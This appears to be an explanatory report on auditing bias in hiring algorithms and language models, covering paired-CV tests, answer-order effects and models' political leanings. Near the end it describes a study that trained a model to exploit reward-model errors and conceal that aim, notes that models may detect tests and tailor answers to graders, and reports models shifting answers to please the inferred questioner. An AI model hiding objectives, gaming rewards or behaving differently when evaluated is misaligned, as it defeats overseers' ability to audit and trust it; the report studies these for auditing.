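The proof needs an assumption about what "generally" means. As the estimated chance of repayment rises, the share of applicants at that level who belong to group B must move in only one direction. This tends to hold when the two groups are about equally hard to assess, which they are not in the example of the red and blue drivers. Simoiu and colleagues called that example quite ordinary, but Gaebler and Goel checked real data on loans, law students, defendants and police stops, and found that the assumption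 held approximately in all of them. This makes the combined test much more credible, though they had to estimate the risks from incomplete records. The test indicated widespread discrimination in searches of black and Hispanic people when applied to 2.8 million police stops in California.

In hiring, either version of the test needs a reliable record of who succeeded. Suppose 80% of black hires and 70% of white hires do well, because the employer held black applicants to a higher standard. If managers fail to credit one in eight of the successful black employees, the records show 70% for both groups, and the audit doesn't detect the double standard. *Fairness Is Not Enough* reports that in the study by Sariola and colleagues, correcting biased labels sometimes reversed the direction of the measured discrimination.

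### When nobody recorded race or gender

Many institutions don't know the race of the people they decide about, so auditors often infer it. A common American method combines surname and address. Suppose half of the people with a certain surname are black and half are white, and a black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in a given neighbourhood. Someone with that surname and an address there has a 75% probability of being black. This calculation assumes that, within each race, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated. To infer gender, auditors typically look up first names in a list that gives the share of men and women among people with each name.

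Random mistakes in assigning people to groups make a gap between the groups look smaller. Suppose 1,000 black and 1,000 white applicants have the supermarket's selection rates of 35% and 50%, and the auditor mislabels 20% of each group as the other. The group labelled black then contains 800 black and 200 white applicants, and the model selected 38% of them. It selected 47% of the group labelled white. The measured impact ratio is 0.81 instead of 0.70, so a model that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it.

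Mistakes that aren't random can have the opposite effect. Suppose 600 of the black applicants live in mostly black neighbourhoods and the model selects 25% of them, while it selects 50% of the 400 who live elsewhere. An auditor who infers race from address labels only the first 600 as black and everyone else as white. The measured selection rates are then 25% for black applicants and 50% for white applicants, so the ratio falls to 0.50. Auditors can reduce such errors by using the probability that each person belongs to each group instead of assigning each person to one group, but the problem remains if the model treats people differently by neighbourhood as well as by race. The best check is to ask a sample of applicants for their race and see how often the method gets it wrong.

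Bommasani and colleagues had no names to work from and did not fill in the missing data. This avoided misclassifying people but made their results depend on who chose to answer. Employers that do not ask face a different risk. Under the EEOC's guidelines, federal agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data if an employer keeps no records and a group is underrepresented in its workforce.

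## What can be learned by changing one detail of a case and asking again?

Changing one detail of a case and asking again can show that the detail affects the decision, which comparing selection rates cannot do. In a paired-input test, an auditor submits two files that differ only in one detail, such as the applicant's name, and compares the decisions. The result holds for the detail, files and instructions the auditor used. LLM audits that differed in these respects have reached opposite conclusions.

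### Invented applicants and real employers

Researchers tested people this way long before they tested programs. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented CVs. They sent most employers two stronger and two weaker CVs, and randomly gave one of each pair a distinctively black name and the other a distinctively white one. CVs with white names got one callback for about every 10 sent, and those with black names got one for about every 15. A white name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience did. A stronger CV raised callbacks by nearly 30% for white names, but by less for black names.

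In the largest experiment of this kind, which Bommasani and colleagues used as a comparison, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,000 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 companies, with up to eight applications per job (*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*). Employers contacted about 25% of applicants with white names and 23% of those with black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against black applicants, and expect about one of the 23 to be a mistake. On average, employers treated men and women alike, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

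### Why a program is easier to test than a recruiter

A recruiter would notice if the same CV arrived twice, first under the name Emily Walsh and then under Lakisha Washington. Researchers therefore usually show each CV to a different person. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) points out that this makes it hard to ask why one CV did better than another. Researchers can compare average results, but they can rarely tell whether race decided a particular application.

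An auditor can run the same file through a program a thousand times under different names without one run affecting the next. Mullainathan later argued, with Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Cass Sunstein, that this can make discrimination easier to prove in an algorithm than in a person, if investigators get access to the algorithm.

An ordinary scoring model gives the same file the same score every time, so two runs are enough to show how it treats that file. An LLM needs more care. Suppose the supermarket chain uses one to screen applicants for its store manager jobs. An auditor could proceed as follows:

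1. Choose the attribute and many ways to signal it. Kline and colleagues used about 500 full names for each combination of race and gender, so that no single unusual name could drive the result.
2. Copy each CV and change only the signal. Check for leftovers, such as a women's football team on the CV of an applicant who is now called Greg.
3. Keep the supermarket's own system prompt, job description and limit on interviews.
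4. Run each version several times, and run some identical copies as well. Differences between identical copies show how much of a gap could be noise.
5. Randomise the order. If the LLM compares two candidates, each should come first half the time. If it picks from a list of answers, the answers should change places.
6. Record how probable the LLM considers each answer, if the vendor makes this available, as well as the verdict.
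7. Count the pairs with different verdicts, and check whether they lean one way more than chance would explain.

Probabilities matter because a skew can exist without changing any verdict. Suppose the LLM gives "interview" a probability of 60% under one name and 66% under the other. If the supermarket interviews everyone above 50%, both versions get an interview and the verdicts don't show the skew. If it raises the threshold to 65%, only the second version gets one.

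An audit by Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, illustrates the last step. They gave 14 LLMs 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real entry-level jobs and asked for a yes or no on each applicant. GPT-3.5, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, gave the two members of a pair different answers in only 1,396 cases. The applicant with the white name won 953 of these and the one with the black name 443. Dividing the difference, 510, by all 24,024 pairs gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points. The pairs with matching answers say nothing about direction, so the significance test uses only the others:

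z = (953 − 443 − 1) / √(953 + 443) ≈ 13.6

This is far above the conventional 1.96, so chance is not a credible explanation.

### Why do audits of hiring LLMs contradict each other?

GPT-3.5's gap was almost exactly the size that Kline and colleagues found among human employers. (Gao and colleagues give the human gap as 1.6 points, but the headline figure in the original study is 2.1.) Newer models behaved differently on the same test. The table shows some of them, with positive numbers where the model favoured white or male names:

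| Model | Race gap (percentage points) | Gender gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | no clear gap | no clear gap |

None of the 13 later models clearly favoured white names, and nine favoured black ones, though two of those results are weak. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in post-training reversed the skew. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023, so they can't tell whether competing models had the same skew at the time.

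The earlier audits also produced conflicting results. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers and can rank CVs by how closely they match a job description. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases. By contrast, An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 CVs, and it gave women higher scores and black men lower ones. An earlier version of that study, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024), estimates that the effect on the chance of being hired is 1 to 2 percentage points.

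*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two CV audits of the same version of ChatGPT, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found neither. The age of the model therefore cannot explain every difference between audit results.

The context in the prompt is part of the explanation. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave the LLM only a CV and an instruction not to discriminate, and the gaps were close to zero. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its public careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected black applicants for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white applicants with the same CVs. Across all their tests, the gaps reached 12 points,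 always in favour of black and female applicants.

Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A higher bar can reveal a small difference in scores that a lower bar hides, as in the supermarket example, but this does not explain why a description of Meta should matter. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the phrases about diversity in Meta's text caused the gap, but it persisted after they deleted those phrases. Their instructions against discrimination might have pushed the models towards black and female applicants. Gao and colleagues gave no such instructions and mostly found smaller gaps.

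The models' explanations did not reveal the skew. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its verdict on 63 CVs when the applicant's race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. An employer who checks an LLM by reading its reasons could easily miss a skew that the paired test detects.

The direction of a skew can also depend on what the auditor asks for. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five LLMs to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. One of the five was a DeepSeek model, yet a DeepSeek model favoured women for interviews in the audit by Gao and colleagues. These results are compatible even if the two models behave alike, because an LLM that has learned that men earn more could estimate higher pay for a man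 and still prefer to interview a woman.

Besides names and pronouns, the male and female versions also differed in how they described the candidate. The men's CVs contained words such as "decisive" and the women's words such as "empathetic", as real CVs and references often do. To separate the two effects, Keita and colleagues gave both versions of 300 CVs the same descriptions. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models tested when the LLM played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when it played a senior expert. The masculine descriptions raised the estimate in every case. An auditor who changed only the names would therefore have measured a smaller gap than one who changed everything, but the larger gap could not have been traced to a cause.

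These studies show that the model, the context and the question can each change the result, but nobody has measured how much of the disagreement each one explains. A published audit of an LLM is therefore a poor substitute for an employer's own test of the same LLM with the prompt and job descriptions it uses. It also helps to test with real applications, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) did with the CVs and interview transcripts of 801 people who had applied to teach in a Texas school district.

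### When the order of the answers decides

Some newer models make decisions without writing any text. They receive a case and a list of possible answers, then return one of those answers and a probability for every answer on the list. The first, Jev, appeared in September 2026, and recruiters already use it to score candidates. Software can act on such answers immediately, without anyone reading them.

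*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports 1,638,000 decisions collected from Jev and 11 other models. Many of the questions come from a standard test of stereotypes. One describes a rich and a poor part of a neighbourhood and asks which group uses drugs, and the correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A model called Laya answered "poor people" with a probability of 83%. When the two groups swapped places in the list of answers, it answered "rich people" with a probability of 84%. An auditor who used only the original order would have concluded that the model was prejudiced against the poor, but it was mostly picking whichever answer came first.

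Swapping the order of two answers changed between 0% and 72.6% of a model's choices, depending on the model and the topic. Rerunning the test with the questions in a different sequence changed only about 0.5% of choices, so ordinary noise does not explain the changes. One model, Von, never changed its choice because its developers had designed it to ignore the order of the options. A buyer could reasonably demand that other vendors' models do the same.

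Jev declined to answer 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, which made it look almost free of bias, but the probability it gave to named groups leaned towards the stereotype across all 11 topics in the test. When asked whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, for example, it gave a 64% probability to declining, 36% to the judge and none to the cook. This lean has no effect while Jev can decline, but a company that removes that option because its software needs a yes or no may bring the lean into its decisions.

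Questions about judges and cooks are not job applications, so these results do not show how often Jev would treat real candidates unfairly.

### From averages to single decisions

A rejected applicant cannot tell from an average gap between groups whether bias affected her own case. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes running a paired test on every decision a system has already made. The auditor changes each applicant's protected attributes, and any known proxies for them, to the values of the most successful group, then scores the application again.

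Suppose the threshold for an interview is 50. An older applicant scored 47 and would have scored 53 with the age-related fields reset, so she was denied an interview because of her age. Another scored 20 and would have scored 32. His age lowered his score by more, but he would have been rejected anyway. An auditor with limited time should look at the first case.

Barach tried this on census records and on the COMPAS data. In the census records, reviewers who checked the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest found 55% of the people harmed by their protected attributes, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group. Barach counts people as harmed if the same reset would have changed their outcome, so the 55% shows only how efficiently the method finds what it defines as harm.

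Correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio, but not to the four-fifths threshold. Some of the features that Barach treated as merit (education, working hours and type of employer in the census records) still carried information about the protected groups. The method can only detect the influence of proxies that the auditor has listed.

### Errands and appointments

LLMs increasingly act as agents that book appointments, order food and send messages for users. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted the paired test to these tasks. They had GPT-5.4 play invented characters of different races, genders and political views, 20 per group, and gave every character the same everyday choice.

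Characters from different demographic groups chose differently in each of the 506 situations collected. In one, only 25% of the "very conservative" characters filled in the census online, while everyone in the other political groups did. Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as an online booking system, 40% of the time, compared with 57% for white, black and Asian characters. If a real agent texted a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate because the user was Native American, the user might lack the records needed for a later complaint.

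Two other models, from Google and Alibaba, ranked the groups in broadly the same order in more than 90% of the situations that Alexander and colleagues reran. But the researchers had searched for differences, discarding or rewriting situations that produced none, so the figure of 506 doesn't measure how common such differences are. The LLM was also told the identity of the person it was playing, whereas a real agent would have to guess the user's identity or learn it from them.

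### A political club on a CV

The scholarship experiment tested people for partisan bias by changing only an applicant's politics. Few such tests of LLMs exist. The closest is an audit by Veldanda and colleagues (2023), who asked early versions of GPT, Bard and Claude whether a CV suited a type of job after adding details that revealed the applicant's race, gender, pregnancy or political views. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* reports that they found limited bias based on politics and pregnancy and none based on race or gender. This summary omits which political side the models disfavoured, and the models are long out of date.

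In a related experiment, *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) swapped the party named as the source of a parliamentary motion and found that GPT-4o-mini was consistently less favourable when that party was right-wing. This does not show that the model would reject a job applicant who supports the party.

Evidence about real employers is also limited. Kline and colleagues listed a political club on about 4% of their CVs, which lowered the contact rate by 0.18 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The scholarship experiment, by contrast, found a strong partisan preference. But the employer estimate combines all political clubs, so if some employers preferred Democrats and others Republicans, the two effects could cancel out, as they did for gender.

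A better test would need at least four versions of each CV. Suppose an LLM recommends 50% of applicants whose CVs list no club, 55% of those with a debating club, 54% with the Young Democrats and 47% with the Young Republicans. Compared with applicants with no club, the Young Democrats seem to gain four points and the Young Republicans to lose three. But the debating club adds five points, which shows that belonging to a club can itself help. Compared with the debaters, the Young Democrats lose one point and the Young Republicans eight. The gap between the two political clubs is seven points whichever baseline is used, so it is the safest figure to report.

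### Does changing a name change a race?

A name can suggest more than race, including education, income and citizenship. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that, strictly speaking, they measured the effect of the "racial soundingness of names". An employer who passes over Lakisha might do so because her name suggests that she grew up poor. To check this, the researchers used birth records to estimate the typical education of mothers of children with each name, and found that it had little relationship with callbacks. Kline and colleagues likewise found no clear differences between first names of the same race and gender. Both results are evidence that employers weren't judging the class associations of particular names, but they can't rule out that employers associate all distinctively black names with poverty.

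The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu raise a more fundamental objection, that an experimenter cannot change a person's race and leave everything else about them the same. In the United States, being black is bound up with where families could live, which schools their children attended and how other people treat them. Changing only the name on a CV therefore does not make it describe the same person with a different race. An experimenter who decides which facts to hold fixed is also deciding which facts count as part of race, and cannot settle that from the data.

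One reply is that a test of discrimination does not need a theory of race. US law forbids employers to treat applicants differently because of the race they perceive. If replacing a name that nearly everyone reads as black changes the decision, the employer should have to explain why, whatever race is. This is a good reply when the test finds a gap.

LLMs allow another reply, because researchers can intervene inside the model. Karvonen and Marks measured how the internal activity of four open models differed between texts about black and white people. They then neutralised that difference while the models read CVs. The gap between black and white names fell below 2.5 percentage points in every test. The same adjustment also shrank the gap between members of alumni networks at historically black colleges and at mostly white ones, although they had derived it without using any college names.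 The models apparently reacted to both cues through something the cues had in common. Race is the obvious candidate, but the adjustment might also have removed associations with class.

Kohler-Hausmann and Hu's objection is stronger when a test finds no gap. Suppose an LLM marks down graduates of historically black colleges. If the auditor changes the name but not the college, both versions lose the same number of points, so the auditor finds no gap even though the LLM puts black applicants at a disadvantage. The pymetrics models did not take names as input, so swapping names would not have changed their scores, yet the outcome audit found adverse impact against black applicants. An auditor who finds no gap between paired CVs should therefore still compare the selection rates of real applicants across groups.

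## Do language models have political leanings, and do these carry over into decisions?

LLMs usually lean left of centre on political questionnaires, but how far depends on the language, the wording and who the model takes the questioner to be. It is much less clear whether the lean carries over into decisions. In the most direct comparison so far, models whose questionnaire answers aligned with left-wing parties mostly aligned with centrist parties when voting on real laws.

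### Five ways to measure a leaning

| Instrument | What the model does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Agrees or disagrees with political statements | Its position on a scale that the questionnaire's designers chose |
| Comparison with polls or votes | Answers a pollster's questions or votes on motions | Which voters or parties its answers resemble |
| Writing requests | Writes an essay, letter or speech about an issue | Which side the text favours |
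| Paired prompts | Helps two users who hold opposite views | Whether both get equally good help |
| User ratings | Answers political questions for readers | How slanted the readers find the answers |

The best-known questionnaire, the Political Compass Test, uses responses to 62 statements to place people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from -10 to 10. The scoring formula is secret, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the test's website. They found that 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one, about monopolies, affects neither. On average, one economic answer can move its score more than twice as far as one social answer can.

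A score near zero is hard to interpret, because random answers also average out at the centre. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model that Debevc and colleagues tested, scored near zero. Its individual answers leaned left about half the time, as random answers would, so it was not meaningfully centrist.

Comparing a model with real voters or parties avoids having to invent a political scale. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* did this with 15,765 motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, stripped of their persuasive preambles. The models voted on each motion, and the researchers counted how often each model agreed with each party. These counts need a baseline, because a model that voted for everything would agree most often with whichever party supported the most motions.

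Few people use a chatbot to fill in questionnaires or vote on motions. IssueBench, a test by Röttger and colleagues, therefore turns requests from real chat logs into templates such as "Write an essay about X" and replaces X with a political issue. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, extended the test to requests for information and opinions, and found that the templates can distort the results. For neutral requests, templates exaggerated two models' lean in whatever direction the inserted wording pointed. Human annotators also found templated requests less realistic than real or LLM-written ones.

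User ratings capture what matters for public trust, but they depend on the readers as well as the model. For example, a conservative may see an answer as left-wing while a socialist sees the same answer as timid.

### The usual result

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models from five companies on the Political Compass Test, another political quiz and 1,540 questions from American opinion polls. All six leaned left on all three. On the poll questions, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 57% to 63% of the time, which is a modest lean. On the 293 questions that divided the parties most, the share rose to between 75% and 82%.

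In the parliamentary study, the models voted most like left-wing and green parties and least like right-wing ones in all three countries. In the Netherlands, however, they resembled the progressive parties on economic issues but were closer to more traditional parties, such as the Christian Democrats, on social issues. The models were mostly small and are now old.

A 2025 study by Westwood and colleagues found that users also perceive LLMs as left-leaning. Five different measures therefore show roughly the same lean, if we count the earlier finding that reward models gave higher scores to left-leaning statements.

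### Swiss questions and Swiss laws

Switzerland is an unusually good place to test whether answers to a political questionnaire predict votes on actual laws. Before elections, candidates and voters fill in Smartvote, a 75-question policy questionnaire. Citizens also vote on laws several times a year, and the parties publish recommendations for these votes. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave the questionnaire to 66 LLMs and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. He then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in the main test, which left eight models.

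On the questionnaire, all 66 models fell within a narrow area to the left of parliament's average. Their answers generally matched parties less the further right those parties were, but the best match for many models was the Green Liberals, a party nearer the centre. Chinese and Western models did not differ detectably.

On average, the models' left lean on the questionnaire didn't carry over to the referendums. Barmettler calculated, for each model, the correlation between a party's place on the left-right scale and the model's agreement with it. A correlation of -1 would mean that agreement fell steadily from left to right. The average was -0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums, and the correlation rose for all eight models. On the referendums, five models agreed most with the Centre party. A model's position on the questionnaire also didn't predict whether its referendum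 votes leaned left or right, although eight models with similar questionnaire results are too few to rule out a connection.

Two models showed little ideological leaning and mostly voted No. Grok voted Yes on only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral's model on eight. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where a Yes was the progressive choice and 94% of those where it was the conservative choice. A model that always votes No agrees with each party as often as that party recommends a No. Swiss left-wing parties more often want change, so such a model will appear to have moved to the right.

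Barmettler's explanation is that LLMs endorse progressive principles but respond more cautiously to concrete laws. This is plausible, but the questionnaire was fairly concrete too, and included a proposal for a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The models were also given arguments for and against each proposal on the questionnaire, but only a short official summary in the main referendum test.

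The scoring also differed. On the questionnaire, "rather yes" counts as 75 and "rather no" as 25, and the formula squares the difference, so a model and a politician who give these two answers still agree 75%. On a referendum, a Yes and a No count as 0% agreement. As Barmettler points out, this means the levels of agreement aren't comparable, though it can't easily explain why the order of the parties changed.

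A more serious problem is that GPT-5.4 may have known many of the results, since it voted with the majority of Swiss voters in 47 of the 48 referendums. Recall could explain the shift to the centre, although Barmettler argues that even perfect recall could not. Suppose the Centre party recommended the winning side in 40 of the 48 referendums and the Social Democrats did so in 25. A model that only repeated the results would agree with the Centre 83% of the time and with the Social Democrats 52% of the time. Models did not match the voters significantly less often on referendums held after their release, which supports Barmettler, but some of these comparisons rest on only eight referendums.

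The Swiss results are good evidence that a model's score on a political questionnaire doesn't necessarily carry over to other tasks. They are weaker evidence that LLMs are centrist, especially since the models in the parliamentary study also voted on concrete proposals and still sided with the left.

### Who does the model think is asking?

LLMs tend to give users the answers they seem to want, which is known as sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether this also happens when the user is an auditor. They again asked the 500 poll questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans, along with the two other questionnaires. They changed only the introduction, which presented the questioner as a progressive Democrat, a conservative Republican, or an academic studying AI. The experiment produced 30,990 answers.

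| Questioner | Poll questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| Academic researcher | within 5 points of "not stated" |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

One sentence about the questioner moved every model from the Democratic to the Republican side. On the Political Compass Test, which the researchers scored from -2 to 2, GPT-5 went from -1.07 to +0.47. The older GPT-4o moved right but stayed left of centre.

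Törnberg and Schimmel measured how closely the models' answers matched each party's and found that the shift towards Republicans was about eight times as large as the shift towards Democrats. The difference is smaller when measured as a share of questions, with shifts of 28 to 62 percentage points towards Republicans and 10 to 17 towards Democrats. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because a model that already sides with Democrats on three quarters of the questions can't move much further in that direction.

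The researchers also asked the models who was probably asking the questions. When the introduction gave no information about the asker, 94% of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic. In 75% of cases, the models predicted that this person would want the Democratic answer, almost as often as for a self-declared progressive (87%). Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that audits partly measure how a model adjusts its answers to suit the auditor.

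The effect is large, but its cause is less certain. The introduction read, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", which a model could take as an instruction to answer like a Republican. Following instructions could also explain why the models furthest to the left moved furthest to the right, although Törnberg and Schimmel argue that it would not. If two models side with Democrats on 70% and 77% of questions, and both then play a Republican who does so on 30%, the second will move further.

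The lean also seems to appear when the questioner isn't an academic. The answers hardly changed for a student doing homework and moved only slightly to the right for a retiree or an "ordinary American". The change for a conservative Republican was more than ten times as large. So an LLM will probably show some left-wing lean to most people who don't mention their politics.

### Why one questionnaire is not enough

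A user's vocabulary can also reveal her politics. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on contested topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They worded each question in two ways, for example with "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. Changing the wording reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. The answers moved towards the politics that the wording suggested.

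This matters for decisions because officials write case files in their own words, and an LLM that summarises the files might treat the same migrant differently depending on the caseworker's wording. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested opinions rather than case files, but an auditor could easily turn their word pairs into a paired-input test.

Debevc and colleagues measured how much the form of a test affects a model's political score. They gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other settings for each model. Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Slovenian could shift a score about as much as French or German, so the results did not divide simply between widely spoken languages and smaller ones. Asking the model to write an answer before choosing an option also changed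 some results.

They conclude that giving a model the questionnaire only once is unreliable. That is true for ranking two similar models or tracking a small change between versions. But the larger models still leaned towards the libertarian left on average across all these variations, so the direction of their lean was much more stable than its size.

### Developers mark their own work

Developers prefer tests that resemble ordinary use. In October 2025, OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, which used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another OpenAI model checked the answers for five faults, such as presenting only one side or expressing a political opinion as the model's own. By this measure, GPT-5 was about 30% less biased than its predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that fewer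 than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, in which users with opposing views asked for the same kind of help, such as a persuasive essay. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally thorough and well supported. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

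Anthropic did not rank its own models first, and it published the prompts so that others could repeat the test. When Anthropic checked the grading, GPT-5 agreed with Claude's judgement of even-handedness on 92% of the pairs in a sample, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. This makes crude favouritism unlikely, but it doesn't show that the grades are right, because two LLMs with the same political blind spot would also agree.

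A more serious problem is that Anthropic both defined even-handedness and trained Claude to meet that definition. The Claude models also ran with a system prompt with instructions to be balanced, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that such differences can affect the scores.

The even-handedness score also doesn't show which side a model favors. Suppose 5% of the 1,350 pairs, about 68, are uneven. A model that gives the conservative the worse answer in all 68 has a political skew. If the worse answer goes to the conservative in 34 pairs and the progressive in the other 34, the model is merely inconsistent, but it gets the same score of 95%. A buyer should therefore ask which side got the worse answer in the uneven pairs, as well as how many there were.

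### Moderating posts in a political role

Political leanings could easily affect content moderation. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* by giving models personas, which are short descriptions of a person for the model to play. Each model took the Political Compass Test under 200,000 personas, and the researchers kept 400 per model that produced extreme results. The models then judged whether posts were hateful while playing these personas.

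Overall accuracy barely changed. Qwen2.5-32B, for instance, was right 80.8% of the time without a persona and 81.3% with one. A company that checked only this figure would conclude that the role made no difference. But when Civelli and colleagues used 688 abusive posts about political groups, the two larger text models protected their assigned side. These are the shares of posts that Llama 3.1 70B flagged:

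| Target of the abuse | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wingers | 61% | 41% |
| Democrats | 65% | 49% |
| Right-wingers | 63% | 76% |
| Republicans | 56% | 68% |

If a platform had equal numbers of posts attacking left-wingers and right-wingers, the left-wing personas would catch 62% of them and the right-wing personas 59%. These totals are similar even though the two kinds of persona miss attacks on different groups. In the smallest text model, however, left-wing personas flagged more abuse than right-wing ones, whoever the target was.

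Debevc and colleagues found smaller effects on hate speech against groups such as women, Muslims and white people. The assigned politics changed the models' estimated probability of hate only a little, while the group attacked clearly affected how well they detected it. Small changes can still affect decisions near a threshold. If a platform removes every post that scores above 50%, and a role adds five points to each estimate, the platform will also remove posts that used to score between 45% and 50%.

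In another task, the models classified the sentiment towards a debate topic as positive or negative. Political roles reduced accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points on average, compared with about 3 points for a centrist role. The task covered only 30 topics, so the exact figures are unreliable.

### What an assigned role reveals about the default model

Assigning a model a role shows what it can do on request. This matters in practice because whoever writes the system prompt could make a moderation model partisan without lowering its accuracy. But a model's ability to imitate both a Democrat and a Republican doesn't show which one it resembles without an assigned role. Civelli and colleagues also deliberately chose extreme personas, so the gaps in the table are probably larger than an ordinary system prompt would cause.

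Debevc and colleagues compared Gemma 3 27B's default answers with those it gave when told to be a centrist. The share of economic statements to which it gave a "strongly" answer fell from 61% to 21%, but the share of its economic answers that pointed left fell only from 71% to 64%. An office that tells its LLM to be neutral may therefore get milder language with much the same lean.

Models also failed to play some roles. When told to be both left-wing and authoritarian, they gave more left-wing answers about the economy, but on social questions most were no more authoritarian than chance. They rarely refused to answer. One model playing this role rejected "an eye for an eye" in favour of rehabilitation. Something in the default model evidently kept it from adopting the authoritarian half of the role, though Debevc and colleagues could not tell whether this came from the training data, safety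 training or the questionnaire itself.

A paired-input test with no assigned role would be a better test of the default model. An auditor could take an abusive post about Democrats, replace "Democrats" with "Republicans", and see whether the model still flags it. The same approach would work for a complaint or a grant application.

### Looking for undisclosed aims inside a model

All these tests rely on what a model writes, so they could miss a political aim that a developer had trained it to conceal. Marks and colleagues tested a similar case in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained an LLM to exploit errors in the reward models that rate its answers. For example, it learned that reward models supposedly give higher ratings to recipes with chocolate, and it added chocolate where it didn't belong. They also trained it not to admit this aim. Four teams then investigated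 the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the aim. They searched the data, provoked the model into behaviour that gave clues, and used a tool that breaks its internal activity into recognisable concepts. The fourth team, which like most buyers could only talk to the model, did not find the aim.

This is encouraging for auditors who have full access, but the researchers had planted the hidden aim, and it was not political. An ordinary political lean may not involve an aim. As with Johnson's program that classifies people by age, there might be no stored rule for an auditor to find.

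Outside tests are also less trustworthy if models can detect them. Chalkidis notes that leading models can already distinguish tests from ordinary use with some reliability, and warns that they might then tailor their answers to the grader's likely preferences. Recent models seem to detect tests more often than older ones. In Chalkidis's own study, LLMs were better than people at telling templated requests from real ones, but he did not show that detecting the difference changed a model's answers.

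### How do LLMs score on the four features of ideological bias?

LLMs lean in a fairly consistent political direction as long as nobody mentions politics first. The lean of the larger models persists through hundreds of changes to the form of the questionnaire, but not when the questioner claims to be a Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel point out that people also adjust their answers to suit an interviewer, but a committed partisan would be unlikely to change sides on most questions because of one sentence.

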